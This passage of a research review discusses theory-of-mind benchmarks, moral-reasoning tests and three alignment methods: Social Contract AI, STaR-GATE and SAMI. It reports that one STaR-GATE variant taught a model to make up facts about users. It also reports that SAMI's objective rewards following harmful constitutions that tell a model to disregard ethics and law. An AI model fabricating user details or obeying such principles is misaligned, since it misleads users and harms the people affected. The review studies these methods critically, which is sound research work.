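| FANToM (conversations people join and leave) | 41% | 79% | 88% |

Much of the gap with people therefore came from losing track of events. But when the researchers examined 40 errors that GPT-4o still made with the program's help, they attributed 27 to faulty reasoning about beliefs and goals.

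The evidence is mixed on whether thinking for longer helps. De Haan and his co-authors found that Claude handled altered stories better with its reasoning switched on. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no consistent advantage for reasoning models on three benchmarks. On the benchmark with the most deeply nested beliefs, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% at the lowest reasoning effort and 69% at the highest.

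Gong and his co-authors conclude that long deliberation harms social reasoning, but some of DeepSeek-R1's errors may have occurred because its answers were cut off. Where they could, the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated at about that length.

### Newer models on moral reasoning

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites OffTheRails among earlier benchmarks, but its experiments use MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should cover. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68% and 72% against the checklists when they discussed 100 of the dilemmas. The checklists the models wrote themselves covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

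Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models are better at moral reasoning than recent critics have claimed. But Mistral 7B, a far weaker model, scored 86% on the same task, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Listing relevant considerations is evidently easy even for small models. How well models weigh them is harder to test, and other researchers cited in the paper found that irrelevant emotional details can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

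## Simulation and training experiments on aligning language models

BigToM and OffTheRails measure how models already behave, but in their other three Stanford papers, Fränken and his co-authors tried to change that behavior. In Social Contract AI, an assistant infers a group's norms from how its members behave. In STaR-GATE, a model learns to ask users what they want, and in SAMI, a model learns to follow written principles. Fränken does not state a position on alignment on his homepage, so these jointly written papers are the best guide to his views.

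### Inferring a group's norms in Social Contract AI

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method that replaces human preference labels with a model's judgments of how well answers fit a constitution. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) object that it is hard to know how well a fixed principle will work when a request is ambiguous or unlike anything in the model's training, and that the principles may carry the biases of whoever wrote them. They argue that people mostly rely on informal agreements, and propose giving an assistant only one fixed instruction, to find out what norms the group follows and act on them. Finding out the norms means inverting a generative model, as in the theory of mind tests.

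The researchers tried the idea in the *ultimatum game*. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum such as $10. If the other player accepts, both get their shares. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. GPT-4 played every part, and the assistant learned in a loop:

1. The researchers give all the simulated users a policy, such as "be selfish when making offers", which never changes. The assistant starts with a random policy.
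2. The users play eight games with one another and two with the assistant, which proposes in one and responds in the other.
3. A separate copy of GPT-4 reads the record of these games and rewrites the assistant's policy so that the assistant will behave like the users.
4. The assistant plays the next round with the new policy. It can't see the earlier games.

The researchers did 20 runs per setting, each with five rounds. GPT-4 never changed, so everything the assistant learned was in the few sentences of its policy.

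Selfish users offered 0% of the money and altruistic users offered 100%. The assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision, but this was an easy test. The users were perfectly consistent, and the rewriting instructions encouraged GPT-4 to push the policy "to the extreme", which suited both groups because their offers were extreme.

In a mixed group of 80% selfish and 20% altruistic users, about 80% of the runs ended with a selfish policy and about 20% with an altruistic one. Fränken and colleagues correctly describe this as matching the group across runs, but the assistant learned only one policy in each run. A real group would presumably have one assistant, which would have about a one in five chance of adopting the minority's norm and ignoring everyone else's. The researchers suggest having the assistant learn several policies in the same run.

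The policies also failed to carry over to new goods. An assistant that had learned from selfish users splitting dollars kept making selfish offers in dollars. When it had to split grams of medicine, its offers moved strongly towards altruism, the starting attitude that the researchers had arbitrarily given it. In a similar run where the researchers asked for reasons, the assistant offered the other player 22 of 33 litres of baby formula and explained that infants need it. The rewriting instructions had asked for a principle that would apply whatever the players were splitting, so the method hadn't worked as intended, though many people would prefer the assistant's answer.

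The users' tone also interfered with the assistant's learning. Some altruistic users were rude, saying things like "You better be grateful for this generous offer, you ungrateful swine!" The assistant learned more slowly from them and still hadn't fully matched their offers after five rounds. Flattery from selfish users had a similar effect.

A deeper problem with copying a group's norms is that some groups have bad ones. GPT-4 was told that the users' principles "might not necessarily be the most ethically just ones" and instructed to match them anyway. A developer who wanted the assistant to refuse in some cases would have to specify those cases, which would reintroduce a fixed principle.

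Later researchers seem to have made little use of the method. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) cites it only in passing, as one way to find out what users want.

### Learning to ask questions in STaR-GATE

A chatbot can find out more directly by asking. Someone who requests a pasta recipe may not think to mention being vegetarian, and a chatbot will usually give a recipe without checking. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is partly due to preference labels. People who label answers see one reply at a time, so a complete answer based on a guess looks better than a question.

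Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a model to ask questions by having it talk to a simulated user. The model being trained, the *Questioner* (Mistral 7B Instruct), receives the user's request but no information about the user. The *Roleplayer*, the larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, answers its questions as an invented person, such as June, who runs a small bistro in Brooklyn. The *Oracle*, GPT-4, receives the request and the description of the person, and writes a "gold" answer. The researchers combined 550 everyday requests with 110 invented people to get 25,500 cases.

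For each training case, the Questioner held ten conversations of up to three questions. The researchers then calculated how probable the gold answer was after each conversation, according to the original model, and kept the conversation with the highest value of

log p(gold answer | request, conversation)

Suppose the gold answer is a recipe for mushroom pasta. The original model might give that text a log probability of −180 after a conversation about diet and −195 after one about saucepans. The gold answer is then about three million times (e¹⁵) more probable after the conversation about diet, so the questions from that conversation go into the training data. This selects questions that bring out something the right answer depends on, without anyone having to define a good question.

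The researchers trained the original model on the selected questions and on an answer the Questioner had written after each selected conversation. They then repeated the process with the improved Questioner. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons, with a sampling error of about five percentage points either way.

The win rate fell to 65% when Mistral 7B Instruct played the user and to 62% when Google's Gemma 7B Instruct did. These models may be worse at playing a character, but the Questioner may also have adapted to Mixtral, the model it trained with. The experiments didn't include real people, who probably differ from Mixtral more than Gemma does.

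Two variations failed. When the researchers trained the model on questions alone, its win rate fell from round to round because it kept asking questions when it should have answered. When they trained it on the Oracle's gold answers, the win rate fell and then settled at 50%. The Oracle's answers mention facts about the user that never came up in the conversation, so the model learned to make such facts up. Training on the Questioner's own answers avoided both problems. The researchers call this *regularization*, which here means keeping the model's way of answering close to what it was before.

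Another test suggests that better questions were only part of the improvement. Andukuri and colleagues had the original model write the final answers, using conversations that the trained model had conducted. The win rate was then only 57% after two rounds and 50% after three, so much of the rise to 72% must have come from making better use of what the user said. The questions did improve by the measure used in training, since gold answers to new requests from new people became more probable with each round.

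That measure depends on the Oracle's personalized answers, which can use personal details oddly. One of the invented people, an astrophysicist called Zara, gets anonymous letters. When the request is about preparing for a job interview, the Oracle tells her to expect surprising questions, "much like the enigmatic letters you've been receiving". GPT-4 wrote these answers and also did the judging for the win rates, so the scores may partly reward useless personal details.

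However, the method may not need an Oracle as strong as GPT-4. With Llama 3 8B Instruct in all three roles, the win rate was 65% after one round, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the Oracle.

### Later work on clarifying questions

STaR-GATE uses only the best of the ten conversations, while Dou and Liu also use the worst. They train the model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the better item in a pair more probable relative to the worse one and needs no separate reward model. They report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods.

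In *Socratic Students* (Ambati, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a small "student" model asks a stronger "teacher" about a problem in mathematics or programming. Instead of using a gold answer, the researchers score each question by how often the student can then solve the problem, which is easier to check and no longer depends on one model's judgment. Training raised the student's success within five attempts by up to 54.7 percentage points in mathematics. However, the researchers had chosen problems that the teacher could solve and the student usually couldn't, which left plenty of room for improvement.

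In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues at Google (2025) started with complete profiles of film viewers and removed one fact at a time. They trained a model to ask the question that would recover each missing fact, starting with broad questions about genre before narrower ones about directors.

A useful assistant also has to know when not to ask questions. STaR-GATE doesn't teach this, because every conversation in its training data contains at least one question. Zhang and colleagues simulated the outcomes of asking a question and of answering directly, and favoured the direct answer when both worked equally well. Their models became about 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask. Even so, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying questions as still rare in practice.

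### How SAMI teaches a model to follow principles

In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (SAMI), Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) start from the hypothesis that a base model already connects principles with behaviour, but only weakly. For example, a short summary becomes slightly more likely if the prompt includes the principle "be brief". Training then only has to strengthen the connection.

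*Mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Here, it measures how well someone could tell from an answer which constitution the model had in its prompt. For a query x, a constitution c and an answer y, it is

I(Y; C | X) = average of log [ p(y | c, x) / p(y | x) ]

where p(y | x) is the answer's probability averaged over all the constitutions. If the model ignores its constitution, the two probabilities are equal and the mutual information is zero.

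Nobody can calculate this exactly for a language model, because there are too many possible answers. The researchers instead maximise an estimate that is, on average, no higher than the true value. They take N constitutions, let the model write one answer under each, and compute

average over j of ½ [ log ( p(yⱼ | cⱼ) / meanₖ p(yⱼ | cₖ) ) + log ( p(yⱼ | cⱼ) / meanₖ p(yₖ | cⱼ) ) ]

with every probability also conditional on the query. The left-hand term compares the same answer under different constitutions. The right-hand term compares different answers under the same constitution. With two constitutions, the probabilities might be:

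| Answer | Under "be brief" | Under "be long-winded" |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Long summary | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The short summary has a probability of 0.6 under its own constitution and a mean of 0.4 across the two, so its left-hand term is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The other terms are the same because the table is symmetrical. If the short summary were equally probable under both constitutions, its term would be log 1, which is 0. The maximum is log 2, or about 0.69, when each answer is impossible under the other constitution. Real answers have tiny probabilities, but the terms depend only on the ratios between them.

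To get such contrasts, the researchers ask a language model to write each principle and its opposite, then combine these into constitutions. The base model answers each query under two constitutions, and training adjusts the model to raise the objective. The researchers then collect new answers from the improved model and train the base model again on those. In the last of three rounds, Mistral 7B needed only six updates on 768 examples. The effect of so little training supports the idea that the connection was already there. Training for too long makes the model produce gibberish.

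### Results of the three SAMI experiments

The first experiment used requests to a chatbot, some of them harmful, and the second used Reddit posts that the model had to summarise. In the third, the principles asked for summaries in 20 different styles, including pirate speech and emojis. GPT-4 judged which of two answers fitted the constitution better:

| Task and trained model | Who wrote the principles | Win rate against its base model | Win rate against Mistral 7B Instruct |
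|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful requests, Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Harmful requests, Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Summaries, Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries, Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Summaries, Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Summaries, Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 68% |
| Summaries in 20 styles, Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 60–68% | Not tested |

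The improvement over the base models is clear, but the comparison with the instruct model is much less so. Each figure comes from 250 queries, so sampling error is about six points either way, which makes 54% and 47% consistent with a tie and 57% and 44% borderline. Fränken and colleagues conclude from the chatbot results that "SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning", which is too strong. Mixtral won clearly, but it is much larger than Mistral 7B Instruct and was already slightly ahead before SAMI training. A comparison with Mixtral's own instruct version would have been fairer.

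GPT-4 also judged only how well the answers fitted the constitution. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model listed tools and steps. After SAMI training, the model replied that picking locks is illegal in most jurisdictions and suggested a locksmith. This answer fits the constitution better, but its legal claim is doubtful.

The best evidence that SAMI teaches something general comes from the 20 styles. The researchers trained Llama 3 70B on 15 of them and kept five for testing. The win rate was 60% for the styles in training and 63% for the new ones, or 68% and 67% when the model reasoned about the principles before writing. However, some of the new styles, such as satirical and sarcastic summaries, were similar to the humorous ones the model had trained on.

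### Human oversight and harmful principles

Fränken and colleagues write that a model can learn to follow constitutions "without using preference labels, demonstrations, or human oversight". Nobody labelled or wrote answers for this training, but the researchers did oversee it in the ordinary sense. They chose which qualities the principles should cover, shortened Claude's chatbot principles by hand, and removed answers that began with "I'm sorry", though this took far less work than collecting thousands of labels. Both models that wrote the principles had also already gone through their developers' instruction training, which normally relies on human examples and judgments. GPT-4 played no role in training, but it judged the results, which affects how far readers can trust the win rates.

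The researchers acknowledge that the same objective could teach a model to follow harmful principles. It rewards answers that reveal which constitution the model was given, whether or not that constitution is good. Half of the constitutions in the chatbot experiment told the model to "disregard ethical and legal integrity", and a harmful answer under one of these raised the objective in the same way as a careful answer under its opposite. The researchers therefore kept the chatbot answers out of their public files. They still expect the ability to follow given principles to do more good than harm, because a developer could use it to make a model stick to protective instructions. That depends on who writes the instructions, and anyone can write them for a model with downloadable weights.

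This is the main practical difference from Constitutional AI, which trains one set of principles into the model through a reward model and reinforcement learning. SAMI needs no reward model, and it trains the model to follow whichever list of principles is in the prompt. It is simpler and more flexible, but the model will probably also follow a list of opposite principles. Large developers now work from much longer documents, such as the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

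### Later tests of SAMI

SAMI had mixed results when Govande (2024) tested it at Stanford on a mixture of tasks. His paper, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, thanks Fränken for his help. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't produce good enough training answers by itself, so Govande took them from its instruct version. This weakens the case that a base model can improve without help. GPT-4 preferred the SAMI model to one trained with DPO in 57.5% of comparisons when it judged how well answers followed the principles, but it rated the two about equal on overall quality. On school mathematics, SAMI raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while ordinary training on the step-by-step answers raised it by 3.2. Govande suggests that SAMI gave "write in LaTeX", a typesetting format, as much weight as "think step by step".

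In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation added a version of SAMI's objective to reinforcement learning, using the broadcaster's editorial policies as the constitution. Their one-billion-parameter model gained 12.11 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 6.92 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They also report the GPQA gain as a relative improvement of 50.81%, which implies a rise from about 14% to 21%. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so the model may mostly have learned to give its answers in the required format.
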